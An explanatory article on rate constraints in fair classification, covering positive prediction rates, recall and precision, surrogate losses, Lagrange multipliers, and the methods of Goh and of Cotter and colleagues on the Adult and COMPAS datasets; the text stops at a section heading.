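# Rate constraints in fair classification: limits on positive prediction rates, precision and recall

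## Classification rates and how constraints on them are written

A rate constraint is a limit on how often a classifier gives a certain answer on a certain set of cases. A lender might require its credit model to approve women at no less than four fifths of the rate for men. A hospital might require a screening model to catch nine in ten tumours in every age band. An auditor can calculate these proportions once the model has made its decisions. A developer can train the model to make as few errors as possible while meeting the constraint.

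Researchers at Google and their university collaborators developed the general idea. In *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) observed that many demands on a working classifier can be expressed using the same few proportions, measured on different sets of data, and they trained linear classifiers to meet these demands. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) called such demands rate constraints and extended the training to nonlinear models such as neural networks. A journal version followed in 2019.

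Many of these demands belong to fair classification, the study of how to keep automated decisions from treating groups of people unequally. Cotter and colleagues caution that fairness is a moral and policy problem, that the right formulation depends on the application, and that some notions of fairness do not concern groups. A rate is a share of some set of people, so a classifier can meet every rate constraint and still make a bad decision about an individual.

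### Rates in a loan example

A binary classifier labels each case positive or negative. Typically it computes a score from the case's features, such as income and payment history, and predicts positive when the score is zero or more. Lending is a common example, which Zaldivar (2020), in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, took from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A positive prediction means the lender approves the loan, and a positive label means the applicant would repay it. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the lender knows who would repay. A real lender seldom finds that out about applicants it rejects.

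Comparing predictions with labels gives four confusion counts. True positives (TP) are repayers the lender approves, and false negatives (FN) are repayers it rejects. False positives (FP) are non-repayers it approves, and true negatives (TN) are non-repayers it rejects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 300 | 100 |
| TP: repayers approved | 240 | 60 |
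| FN: repayers rejected | 60 | 40 |
| FP: non-repayers approved | 60 | 60 |
| TN: non-repayers rejected | 240 | 240 |
| Approval rate, (TP+FP)/all | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Recall, TP/(TP+FN) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate, FP/(FP+TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision, TP/(TP+FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, (TP+TN)/all | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Group B's approval rate is 0.6 of group A's. (Readers who go to the 2018 preprint should know that its running text defines recall as TP/(TP+FP), which is the formula for precision. The slip does not affect the paper's table of metrics.)

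A single notation covers most of these figures. A partition is any subset of the data used to measure a rate, and partitions may overlap. For a partition D, the positive prediction rate p+(D) is the share of members the classifier labels positive, and p-(D) is the share it labels negative. Let A and B stand for the two groups, A1 and B1 for the repayers in each, and A0 and B0 for the non-repayers. Then the approval rate of group A is p+(A) = 0.50, its recall is p+(A1) = 0.80, and its false positive rate is p+(A0) = 0.20. Goh and colleagues treat every partition as unlabelled. They split a labelled dataset into two partitions, one for each label, and then compute rates from the classifier's decisions alone.

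Three fairness criteria recur in this literature. Demographic parity requires equal positive prediction rates across groups, and equal opportunity requires equal recall. Equalized odds, as Hardt, Price and Srebro define it, requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal recall and equal false positive rates. The example classifier fails both demographic parity and equal opportunity by 20 percentage points, but its false positive rates are equal across groups, so it meets one of the two conditions of equalized odds.

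These criteria can conflict even when a classifier makes no mistakes. A perfect lender would approve 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B. Recall would be 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups, so equalized odds would hold exactly. Hardt, Price and Srebro consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. But the approval rates would be 0.50 and 0.25, further apart than they are now.

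### The general form

Cotter and colleagues call any condition of the following shape a rate constraint:

α1·p+(D1) + β1·p-(D1) + … + αK·p+(DK) + βK·p-(DK) ≤ κ

D1 to DK are partitions, the α's and β's are fixed weights, and κ is the limit. Requiring the weights to be non-negative does not restrict which constraints can be written, even though comparing groups involves subtraction. Every case is classified as either positive or negative, so p+(D) + p-(D) = 1, and subtracting p+(D) is the same as adding p-(D) and subtracting 1.

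Take the demand that group A's approval rate exceed group B's by at most 0.05:

p+(A) - p+(B) ≤ 0.05

Replace -p+(B) by p-(B) - 1, and move the 1 to the right-hand side:

p+(A) + p-(B) ≤ 1.05

The same step replaces any negative weight -c on a rate with a weight of c on the opposite rate and raises the limit by c. The example classifier gives 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, which exceeds the limit of 1.05 by 0.15. The gap of 0.20 exceeds the permitted 0.05 by the same amount.

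| Goal | Rate constraint | Value now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, gap at most 0.05 | p+(A) + p-(B) ≤ 1.05 | 1.20 | missed by 0.15 |
| Demographic parity as a ratio, B at least 0.8 of A | 0.8·p+(A) + p-(B) ≤ 1 | 1.10 | missed by 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity, gap at most 0.05 | p+(A1) + p-(B1) ≤ 1.05 | 1.20 | missed by 0.15 |
| Equalized odds, gaps at most 0.05 | the equal opportunity line, and p+(A0) + p-(B0) ≤ 1.05 | 1.20 and 1.00 | missed by 0.15, and met |
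| Recall of at least 0.7 in group B | p-(B1) ≤ 0.3 | 0.40 | missed by 0.10 |
| Accuracy of at least 0.75 in group B | 0.25·p-(B1) + 0.75·p+(B0) ≤ 0.25 | 0.25 | just met |

Each gap constraint in the table limits the gap in one direction only. A lender who also wants to limit a gap in group B's favour adds p+(B) + p-(A) ≤ 1.05. Setting a minimum accuracy for every group takes one constraint per group. The weights in each constraint are the group's shares of repayers and non-repayers, here 0.25 and 0.75, which come from the data and are fixed before training begins.

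A floor on precision takes the linear form only after a developer multiplies through by precision's denominator, the number of approvals, which changes with the classifier. A cap on the overall share of positive predictions needs a single term, p+(D) ≤ κ. Churn, the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one, also fits this form if the data are partitioned by the old classifier's decisions. Constraints on approval rates and churn, and the overall cap, need no repayment labels, so a developer can impose them using large unlabelled datasets, which cost far less to collect.

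Demographic parity does not specify how the lender should close the gap. If group A's approvals stay the same, group B's approval rate has to rise to 0.45, which means increasing approvals from 120 to 180. Only 40 of the rejected applicants in group B would repay, so at least 20 of the 60 additional loans would go to people who would not. The lender could instead leave group B's approvals unchanged and cut group A's from 300 to 210. Both changes satisfy the inequality, so the choice between them depends on the training objective, which is usually the error rate.

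The 0.05 in these examples is the slack, the margin by which a constraint may miss exact equality. Cotter and colleagues recommend allowing some slack because it makes the optimisation easier. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) instead write demographic parity as a strict equality between each group's positive rate and that of the whole population, and they propose an algorithm that handles equalities directly. They argue that loosening the equality into a band can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict, while a very narrow band can make even a well-behaved problem numerically unstable. Slack is therefore a policy choice as well as a numerical one, and anyone who reports that a model "satisfies demographic parity" should report the margin too.

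### Why training needs surrogates and multipliers

The general form of a rate constraint is linear in the rates but not in the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This nonlinearity causes most of the technical difficulty in the subject.

Group B has 400 applicants, so its approval rate can only change in steps of 1/400. A tiny change to a parameter usually moves no applicant's score across zero, so no decision changes and the rate stays the same. The rate's gradient, the slope that training algorithms follow downhill, is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the few points where a score crosses zero and the rate jumps. This means a training algorithm can't use the gradient to determine which way to adjust the parameters.

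Rate constraints can also make the optimisation problem non-convex, even for the simplest linear model. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is always permitted. For example, two applicants have feature values 1 and -1, the score is w times the feature, and the model approves scores of zero or more. A constraint allows at most half of the applicants a loan. Setting w = 1 approves one applicant and w = -1 approves the other, so both settings are permitted. Their average, w = 0, gives both applicants a score of zero and approves both, which violates the constraint. Without convexity, much of the theory that guarantees a best solution no longer applies.

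The usual way around the flat gradient is to replace the zero-or-one count with a surrogate, a function with useful slopes. Two common surrogates are the hinge and the ramp. The hinge, max(0, ½ + score), is zero for scores below -½ and then rises in a straight line without limit. The ramp follows the hinge up to 1 and stays there. The hinge is convex, and sums of convex functions remain convex as long as the weights are non-negative, which is one practical reason for removing the minus signs. But Goh and colleagues judge the hinge ill-suited to constraints on rates because it has no upper limit. Ten approved applicants with scores of 0.5 add 10 to a hinge total, but so does one approved applicant with a score of 9.5. The ramp gives the correct counts, 10 and 1, but it is not convex.

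A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability, can serve the same purpose. A tutorial for Cooper, a software library for constrained training, uses it to require that a model assign at least 70% of points to one class. The tutorial constrains the average predicted probability of that class instead of the proportion of points, because raising one tends to raise the other. Surrogates remain standard practice. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) keeps the positive rates of two groups within a fixed factor of each other on the recidivism dataset COMPAS. It replaces the original non-convex constraints with the hinge and a smoothed variant of it. A classifier that satisfies the surrogate may still violate the true constraint, or it may overshoot the constraint and lose accuracy unnecessarily.

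A surrogate supplies a slope, but the developer still has to decide how much weight the constraint gets against the error rate. A Lagrange multiplier is a non-negative weight that adjusts itself for this purpose. Training minimises

error + λ × (left-hand side of the constraint - κ)

and after each round it raises λ if the constraint is violated and lowers it, never below zero, if there is room to spare. Take the recall floor of 0.7 in group B and a step size of 0.5, with λ starting at zero. The present classifier misses by 0.10, so λ rises to 0.05. If the next version reaches a recall of 0.66, the shortfall of 0.04 takes λ to 0.07. If the one after that reaches 0.73, the surplus of 0.03 brings λ back to 0.055, and training turns more of its effort to accuracy. Each constraint has a multiplier of its own. One that keeps growing is a useful warning that the model may be unable to satisfy its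 constraint at all.

Cotter and colleagues point out that with non-convex models, the adjustment may swing back and forth without settling. Their two-player method builds on the fact that the update of λ in the procedure above uses only the value of the rate, which a program can count exactly, and not its slope. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) found no standard, widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints, and built a benchmark from US census data to compare candidate methods.

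### Constraints and penalties

Instead of using multipliers, a developer could use a penalty with a fixed weight, for example by minimising the error rate plus half the approval gap. Penalties are simple and run on ordinary training software, but Cotter and colleagues give two reasons for preferring constraints.

Constraints have two advantages over penalty weights. One is that a constraint such as 80% recall in India means the same thing whether it stands alone or beside a hundred similar requirements for other places. If a lender instead puts a weight of one half on the approval gap, a point of gap counts as much as half a point of accuracy, but the weight doesn't determine how large the gap will be. Adding a second penalty for recall will probably change the gap, especially if the two penalties use different datasets. The other advantage is that a stated limit is easy to verify afterwards.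 Goh and colleagues note that multipliers are penalty weights too, but the algorithm chooses them to meet limits the user has set in real-world terms.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more strongly for constraints over penalties and test the argument. They took a small classification task from Cotter and colleagues, required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%, and tried twenty penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None landed on 70%. The fourteen smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With a Lagrange multiplier, fifteen of twenty step sizes on the same grid landed on 70%, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the closest penalty. The researchers concede that a finer sweep might well have found a weight that works, so the experiment is evidence about how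 much work tuning takes. That work is trivial on a task that trains in under six seconds, but not on a large network, where every attempt is a full training run.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the constrained solution, however finely the developer sweeps the values. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable problem: minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos(x) is about 0.87. With a penalty in place of the limit, the problem becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x). If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and the limit is broken. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but raises cos(x) to 1. At c = 1 both endpoints are minima, so no weight produces π/6. In convex problems, some weight always recovers the constrained solution. Training a neural network is not a convex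 problem, so the developer cannot know in advance whether a suitable weight exists.

Their accountability objection applies most directly to fairness. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the fairness requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas a developer who raises a limit from 0.05 to 0.10 has to write down the new number, which others can then contest.

Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty describes the problem better when the quantity is a preference with no natural threshold. They also grant that constrained training can oscillate and add settings to tune. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, though penalties don't prevent this either. The argument depends mainly on whether a requirement is negotiable. A lender legally required to keep approval rates within a set ratio already has a limit, and a penalty weight would discard that information.

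### Forerunners

Neyman-Pearson hypothesis testing, a classical part of statistics, contains a special case of rate constraints. The analyst fixes the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and then looks for the test that misses the fewest true cases. If D1 is the set of true cases and D0 the rest, the task is to minimise p-(D1) subject to p+(D0) ≤ α. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) developed a theory for learning such classifiers from examples.

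Scott and Nowak compare capping the false alarm rate with assigning a cost to each kind of error, and make points that recur in the later debate about penalties. It is hard to state objectively how many times worse a missed tumour is than a needless follow-up. A cap can be easier to justify. For example, the operators of a network intrusion detector can set it to match the number of flagged events their staff can check. The cap also does not depend on how common each class is, which matters when tumours are far more common in a cancer research institution's records than in the general population. Scott and Nowak argue that the choice between a cap and costs should depend on which people can set more realistically. Because the classifier learns from a finite sample, the cap holds on new cases only with high probability.

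The other forerunner concerns the share of positive predictions. In *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization* (2007), Mann and McCallum proposed label regularisation for problems with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The user supplies the rough proportion of each class, and training adds a penalty that grows as the model's average predictions on the unlabelled data move away from those proportions. As with a rate constraint, the user states a target rate, but the method enforces it with a fixed penalty weight and measures the average predicted probability instead of the share of positive predictions.

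Mann and McCallum found that this last feature occasionally led the method to settle on a model that predicted the population's class proportions for every example. In the loan example, 400 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. A model that gives every applicant a 0.4 chance of repaying matches the target average exactly, but a lender who approves only those above 0.5 would approve nobody. To counter this, Mann and McCallum sharpened the predicted probabilities, pushing each towards 0 or 1, so that their average would be closer to the actual share of positive decisions.

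## Demographic parity on census income data: the method of Goh and colleagues

A model's average predicted probability can match a target while its share of positive decisions misses it, as with the lender who approved nobody. Goh and colleagues faced this mismatch in 2016 when they trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint. They found a way to give the average probability an exact meaning, but this made the optimization problem non-convex, and they had to solve it in stages.

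Goh and colleagues used Adult, a benchmark dataset from the 1994 US census. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. There are 32,561 training examples and 16,281 test examples, each with 123 features that describe attributes such as education, relationship status, race and gender. About six times as many men as women have a positive label. The ratio of positive rates is smaller because the data contain more men than women, but a classifier that made no mistakes would still label men positive at a much higher rate. A tight demographic parity constraint therefore has to reduce accuracy here.

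Let M be the men and F the women. The constraint is

p+(M) ≤ p+(F)/κ

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. (In this section κ is a ratio between two rates, and not the limit on the right-hand side of the general form.) The reference value is κ = 0.8, which corresponds to the 80% rule in US law and lets the men's rate be at most 1.25 times the women's. Multiplying by κ and replacing -p+(F) with p-(F) - 1 gives the standard form:

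κ·p+(M) + p-(F) ≤ 1

A classifier that labels 30% of men and 15% of women positive has a constraint value of 0.24 + 0.85 = 1.09, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.09. The constraint only restricts how far the positive rate for women can fall below the rate for men, so a classifier that favoured women would satisfy it.

### The ramp as a probability

The linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and subtracts a threshold to get a score. Goh and colleagues look for the weights that minimise the error rate plus a small penalty on the size of the weights, subject to the constraint. The error rate is a weighted sum of rates: the share of high earners times their negative rate, plus the share of low earners times their positive rate. Every term except the penalty is based on counts of decisions, so this first version of the problem has the flat gradients described earlier.

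They replace each count with the ramp,

σ(z) = max(0, min(1, ½ + z))

and read σ(z) as the probability that the classifier gives a positive answer to someone with score z. A person with a score of -0.5 or less never gets a positive answer, a person with a score of 0.2 gets one 70% of the time, and a person with a score of 0.5 or more always gets one. If the classifier really does decide by drawing lots in this way, the average of σ over a partition is exactly its expected positive prediction rate, and the method approximates nothing. Goh and colleagues point out that the idea is less odd than it looks, because logistic regression also treats labels as random draws during training.

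Most developers want a classifier that gives the same person the same answer every time. They can get one by keeping the trained weights and giving a positive answer whenever the score is zero or more. The ramp then only approximates the counts, sometimes poorly. Suppose every man scores 0.1 and every woman scores -0.02. The ramp gives rates of 0.60 and 0.48, whose ratio is exactly 0.8, so the constraint holds. But a threshold at zero labels every man positive and every woman negative. Satisfying the constraint in training therefore guarantees it only for the randomised classifier, in expectation on the training data, and not for the thresholded one.

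Only the ramp has an upper limit, so a man with a score of 5 counts as 1 under the ramp and as 5.5 under the hinge. If the other nine men in a group of ten score -1, the ramp correctly gives the group a positive rate of 0.10, while the hinge gives 0.55.

### Solving the problem in convex rounds

Goh and colleagues keep the hinge's convexity by using the hinge only for people whose hinge value is accurate at the moment, and a constant for everyone else. Which function a person gets depends on his or her score under the current weights:

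| Current score | Stand-in for "labelled positive" | Stand-in for "labelled negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | 1, whatever the new score | max(0, ½ - new score) |
| From -½ to ½ | max(0, ½ + new score) | max(0, ½ - new score) |
| Below -½ | max(0, ½ + new score) | 1, whatever the new score |

Each stand-in is convex, never falls below the ramp, and equals the ramp at the current score. Optimisers call the resulting procedure majorization-minimization, because it repeatedly builds an upper bound and minimises that. It runs as follows:

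1. Start from weights that satisfy the ramp version of the constraint.
2. Compute everyone's score and pick the stand-ins from the table.
3. Solve the convex problem that results.
4. Take the new weights and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

On Adult, Goh and colleagues start with all the weights at zero. Everyone then has a score of zero and a one-half chance of a positive answer, so every rate in the problem is one half. The left-hand side of the constraint is 0.8 × ½ + ½ = 0.9, which is below 1, and it stays at or below 1 for any κ up to 1. Since a score of zero falls in the middle row of the table, the first round is an ordinary hinge problem. In that round, a man with a score of 5 counts as 5.5 people in the constraint. If his score is still high when the round ends, the second round counts him as 1, and the resulting slack lets the solver raise other scores.

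No round can increase the ramp objective. Suppose it is 0.30 at the current weights. The bounded objective has the same value there, so the solver can always get 0.30 by changing nothing, and it returns something at or below that, perhaps 0.27. The ramp objective never exceeds its bound, so it is now at most 0.27. Similarly, the solver keeps the bounded left-hand side of the constraint at or below 1, and the ramp version is no larger. A developer can therefore stop after any round and have a classifier that satisfies the ramp constraint.

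The procedure can still stop short of the best classifier, and where it stops depends on the starting weights. A man whose score has passed ½ counts as 1 in the next round, even if his new score would be -3. Lowering his score therefore does not help meet the limit, so the solver lowers the scores of men near the boundary instead. Different starting weights would have put different men beyond ½.

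### Finding the weights and the multiplier

Each convex round still has a constraint. Goh and colleagues handle it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the earlier example of the recall floor, but they update λ differently. For any fixed λ, the round amounts to training a support vector machine with a separate weight on each example. A support vector machine is a classifier that minimises hinge losses plus a penalty on the size of its own weights, and fast software for training one has existed for years.

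The loan example shows what these weights look like. Take the 600 applicants in group A and the 400 in group B, the constraint 0.8·p+(A) + p-(B) ≤ 1, and λ = 0.1. Scale the weights so that an ordinary error counts 1. In the first round each applicant exerts these pulls on the classifier:

| Applicant | Pull towards approval | Pull towards rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1 | 0.13 |
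| Group A, would not repay | 0 | 1.13 |
| Group B, would repay | 1.25 | 0 |
| Group B, would not repay | 0.25 | 1 |

The label supplies a pull of 1, and the constraint supplies the rest. The constraint pulls harder on each member of group B because the group is smaller, so each decision changes its rate more. At λ = 0.4 the two pulls on a non-repayer in group B would be equal, and the objective would favor neither answer. In later rounds, a person to whom the table assigns a constant no longer pulls in that direction.

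The remaining step is to find the right λ. For each λ, the solver returns the lowest possible value of the objective plus λ times the amount by which the classifier misses the limit. Plotted against λ, these values form a curve that bends downwards, and its peak gives the solution of the round. Each training run gives one point on the curve and the slope of a straight line through that point that the curve can't rise above. The slope is the amount by which the trained classifier misses the limit. Suppose λ = 0 gives a value of 0.30 and a classifier that misses by 0.2, while λ = 1 gives 0.35 and a classifier with 0.1 to spare. The two lines cross at λ = 0.5, at a height of 0.40. The height of the peak must therefore lie between 0.35 and 0.40, and λ = 0.5 is the next value to try. The search stops when the gap between these two bounds is small enough.

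This is a cutting-plane method. It works with approximate solutions, so the early training runs can be quick and inaccurate, and only the last few need to be precise. The Adult problem has a single constraint, so the search is over one number, and Goh and colleagues used a simplified version of the method for that case.

### The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, had already tried to keep the ratio of two groups' positive rates above a chosen percentage. They saw the same two obstacles, non-convexity and flat gradients, and constrained the covariance between group membership and the score instead. For two groups, this covariance equals the difference between their average scores multiplied by both groups' population shares. A limit c on the covariance therefore limits how far apart the average scores may be.

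The average score is a linear function of the weights, so the problem stays convex, and a solver can find the best trade-off between training loss and covariance. Zafar and colleagues also keep the sensitive attribute out of the features, so their classifier needs people's gender during training but not when it makes decisions. This matters where the law forbids decisions based on gender. The 123 features in the experiment of Goh and colleagues include gender, although their method doesn't require it. Zafar and colleagues offer a reversed version for employers who can justify some disparity on business grounds. It makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the training loss within a chosen limit, for example 5% above that of the unconstrained classifier.

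The weakness of the covariance constraint is that the covariance can be zero even when the groups' positive rates differ. Suppose five of ten men score 1 and five score -1, while one of ten women scores 9 and nine score -1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but half of the men get a positive answer and only a tenth of the women do. The covariance can also be large when the positive rates are equal, as when every man scores 5 and every woman scores 1, so that everybody gets a positive answer. Zafar and colleagues state that equal positive rates imply a covariance near zero given enough data, but the second example shows that they don't. They do describe the covariance as a proxy for the ratio of positive rates, and report that lowering c moves that ratio toward 1.

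Goh and colleagues show that the covariance constraint is a rate constraint with a straight line as the surrogate. It replaces the zero-or-one count of positive predictions with the score itself, so the difference between two groups' positive rates becomes the difference between their average scores. Like the hinge, the line has no upper limit, but it also has no lower limit, so one woman with a very high score can offset many rejections.

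### Results on Adult

Goh and colleagues trained support vector machines under a limit on the difference in average scores, using many values of c, and trained their own classifiers using many values of κ. They plotted each classifier's error on the test set against its fairness ratio, which is the men's positive rate divided by the women's. A ratio of 1 is parity, and 1.25 is the limit under the 80% rule. Each point is an average over 100 runs. In the plot, the ratios run from 1 to 6 and the errors from 15% to 20%.

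Their method was much more accurate than the covariance constraint at any given ratio. It also reached ratios that no value of c could produce, which fits the example of the woman who scores 9, since equal average scores need not mean equal rates. It was easier to control too. A developer who wants a ratio of 1.25 sets κ to 0.8 and gets a ratio close to that on the test data. With the covariance constraint, the developer has to try values of c and measure the resulting ratios, because a unit of covariance has no meaning outside the model.

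Goh and colleagues plotted both the randomised and the thresholded classifier. They concluded that thresholded classifiers "seem to work better in practice", although in theory the randomised one should do better because the constraint applies to it exactly. Their evidence is clearest in a second experiment, on limiting churn, where thresholding did significantly better. Thresholding gives up the training guarantee, so a developer should measure the thresholded classifier's rates directly before using it.

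Goh and colleagues give the results as plots without a table, so they don't report exactly how much accuracy was lost at κ = 0.8. The ratios are averaged over 100 runs, so the plots don't show how often a single classifier broke its limit. They also note that a developer with only one constraint can often meet it roughly by training without the constraint and then shifting the decision threshold, but they did not include this method in the Adult comparison. The results are good evidence that constraining the rates works better than constraining the average scores, but they don't show that the full procedure is necessary for a problem with one constraint.

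### Limits of the method

The method depends on the score being linear in the weights, which makes its hinge convex. The hinge of a neural network's output is not convex, so the stand-ins in the table no longer produce problems that a solver can finish reliably. Goh and colleagues can handle curved boundaries by transforming the features in advance, and in the churn experiment they expanded 31 features into roughly 30,000 this way. But the transformation is fixed, so the model can't learn it from the data as a neural network would.

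Adding constraints makes the search for multipliers harder because each constraint adds a dimension to the space being searched. Goh and colleagues estimate that part of the computation grows with the square of the number of constraints and with the square of the number of partitions. That estimate assumes that a computer can find the centre of mass of a many-sided shape in that space, which is hard in general, and they call the assumption unrealistic. In some experiments they used a simpler rule for choosing the next multipliers, but they have no proof of how fast it converges.

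The nested method is also slow, because each round searches over multipliers and each step of that search trains a support vector machine. Earlier researchers who used the ramp loss for Neyman-Pearson problems needed up to ten times less computation than with a hinge loss, but Goh and colleagues say their own method has no such advantage.

The procedure also needs a feasible starting point. Setting all the weights to zero works on Adult only because the constraint compares two rates, which are equal at that point. The same start would violate a 10% cap on positive predictions, because it gives a positive prediction rate of one half. Shifting the threshold solves that problem, but it doesn't help when a classifier needs a recall of at least 0.9 and a false positive rate of at most 0.2. With all the weights at zero, recall and the false positive rate are equal at any threshold, so the developer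 would first have to find a classifier that meets both limits.

Goh and colleagues prove a bound on how much more the randomised classifier can violate the constraint on new data than on the training data. The bound tightens as the partitions grow and loosens as the penalty on the weights shrinks. It is too loose to be useful with the Adult settings, where the penalty's coefficient is 1/32,561. Even if no example's features had a combined length above 1, the bound would allow a rate on new data to exceed the training rate by more than 700, although no rate can exceed 1. The test ratios were close to the requested ones in the experiments, but the theory doesn't explain why.

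### The same constraint in 2026

Ten years later, people who design general solvers for constrained problems use this kind of constraint as a test case. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* takes its COMPAS problem from the 2016 paper. The two groups have 2,462 and 637 people, and Lin and Zhang require each group's positive rate to be at least 0.9 times the other's. They define the rates with the same ramp and train on 4,115 examples.

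They solve the problem only once, to high precision, with the hinge or its smoothed variant in place of the ramp. The hinge gives the same constraint as the opening round of Goh and colleagues' procedure from the all-zero start. The smoothed variant is the curve log₄(1 + e^z). Other researchers use a sigmoid, which stays below 1 as the ramp does but is not convex. The functions give quite different counts for the same person:

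| Stand-in | Score -5 | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 5 | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | yes |
| Smooth curve, log₄(1 + e^z) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.61 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | no |
| Straight line (covariance constraint) | -5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | yes |

The smooth curve lies below the ramp for scores around 0.5, so, unlike the hinge, it can miss a violation of the constraint. Suppose everyone in the smaller group scores 0.3 and everyone in the larger group scores 0.16. The ramp gives rates of 0.80 and 0.66, a ratio of 0.825, which is below the required 0.9. With the smooth curve in place of the ramp, the left-hand side of the constraint comes to 0.999, just inside the limit of 1, whereas the hinge would put it above the limit.

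Lin and Zhang compare their algorithm with the one in *An Adaptive Parameter-free and Projection-free Restarting Level Set Method* (2020), which guesses many possible values of the lowest achievable loss and works on all of them in parallel. Their algorithm needed fewer gradient evaluations with both surrogates, and it came within one millionth of the best surrogate objective and of satisfying the surrogate constraints. It also computes a certificate, a number that bounds the remaining violation, so a developer can tell when to stop without knowing the best answer in advance. Goh and colleagues' procedure has no comparable certificate for the ramp problem as a whole. Lin and Zhang report no error rates for the finished classifiers and no positive rates for the two groups, so their experiment doesn't show how fair the classifiers are.

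Other solvers keep the problem non-convex. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the sigmoid and requires a minimum rate of positive outcomes for one target group. Its algorithm checks curvature as well as slope before stopping, because a non-convex problem can have flat points that are not minima. *A Fletcher's Augmented Lagrangian-Based Stochastic First-Order Method for Nonconvex Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2026) sets a similar minimum for a minority group on the Adult data. All four algorithms it compares eventually met that minimum, and the new one reached the lowest loss for the same number of samples.

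The covariance constraint is also still in use. *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (2026) trains a logistic regression under limits on the difference between groups' average scores, for randomly chosen pairs of groups. Each limit is two linear inequalities, so the limits are convenient for testing a solver that has to satisfy many constraints at once. Groups with similar average scores can still receive positive decisions at different rates.

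## Equal opportunity in recidivism prediction: the two-player method of Cotter and colleagues

The method of Goh and colleagues needs a score that is linear in the weights, and it slows down with each added constraint. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, described a replacement that can train neural networks with ordinary gradient steps. Cotter and colleagues then tested it on seven datasets with several kinds of rate constraint. On COMPAS, the smallest, they trained a network to predict reoffending under an equal opportunity constraint. Their 2018 preprint and the 2019 journal article give the same COMPAS figures.

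### The recidivism problem

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score that some US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica collected the records of people who had received a score, including whether they later reoffended. Cotter and colleagues trained their own classifier on these records with 31 features, splitting the data into 4,320 people for training, 612 for validation and 1,225 for testing. The classifier is a small neural network with two layers and ten hidden units. A positive prediction is a prediction that the person will reoffend.

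The constraint covers four groups: Black people, White people, men and women. The groups overlap, since a Black man belongs to two of them, and the network's features include group membership. Let D1 be everyone who reoffended and Dk1 the reoffenders in group k. For each group the constraint is

p+(Dk1) ≤ p+(D1) + 0.05

so no group's recall may exceed the overall recall by more than 5 percentage points. (The preprint prints the slack as ".05%", but the accompanying text makes clear that 5 points is meant.) In the standard form this is p+(Dk1) + p-(D1) ≤ 1.05.

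In lending, an equal opportunity constraint protects a group from getting too few positive predictions, because a positive prediction brings a loan. In recidivism prediction, a positive prediction counts against the person, so the constraint caps positive predictions, but only among people who did reoffend. It doesn't limit false positives, the error that most harms people who would not have reoffended. Equalized odds would add a second set of caps for those people. Any bias in the labels also carries over to the constraint, because the data include only reoffending that the authorities found out about. Cotter and colleagues warn that label-based fairness goals are less compelling when the labels are not fully trustworthy.

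The cap also restricts groups with fewer reoffenders more tightly, because a group with more reoffenders pulls the overall rate closer to its own. Suppose men make up 80% of the reoffenders. If men's recall is 0.65 and women's is 0.40, the overall recall is 0.60, so men are exactly at the limit even though their recall is 25 points higher than women's. Women's recall can exceed men's by only about 6 points. A developer could instead constrain the gap between each pair of groups directly, but Cotter and colleagues have found that comparisons with the whole dataset usually work better, because a constraint measured on few people is more likely to overfit or to produce a degenerate classifier.

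They also prefer additive slack, as used here, to multiplicative slack, because training can loosen a multiplicative constraint by raising the overall false positive rate. Suppose a constraint limits each group's false positive rate to 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 0.20, a group's rate may be 5 percentage points higher. If training raises the overall rate to 0.40, the group's rate may be 10 points higher.

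### Why the ordinary Lagrangian fails

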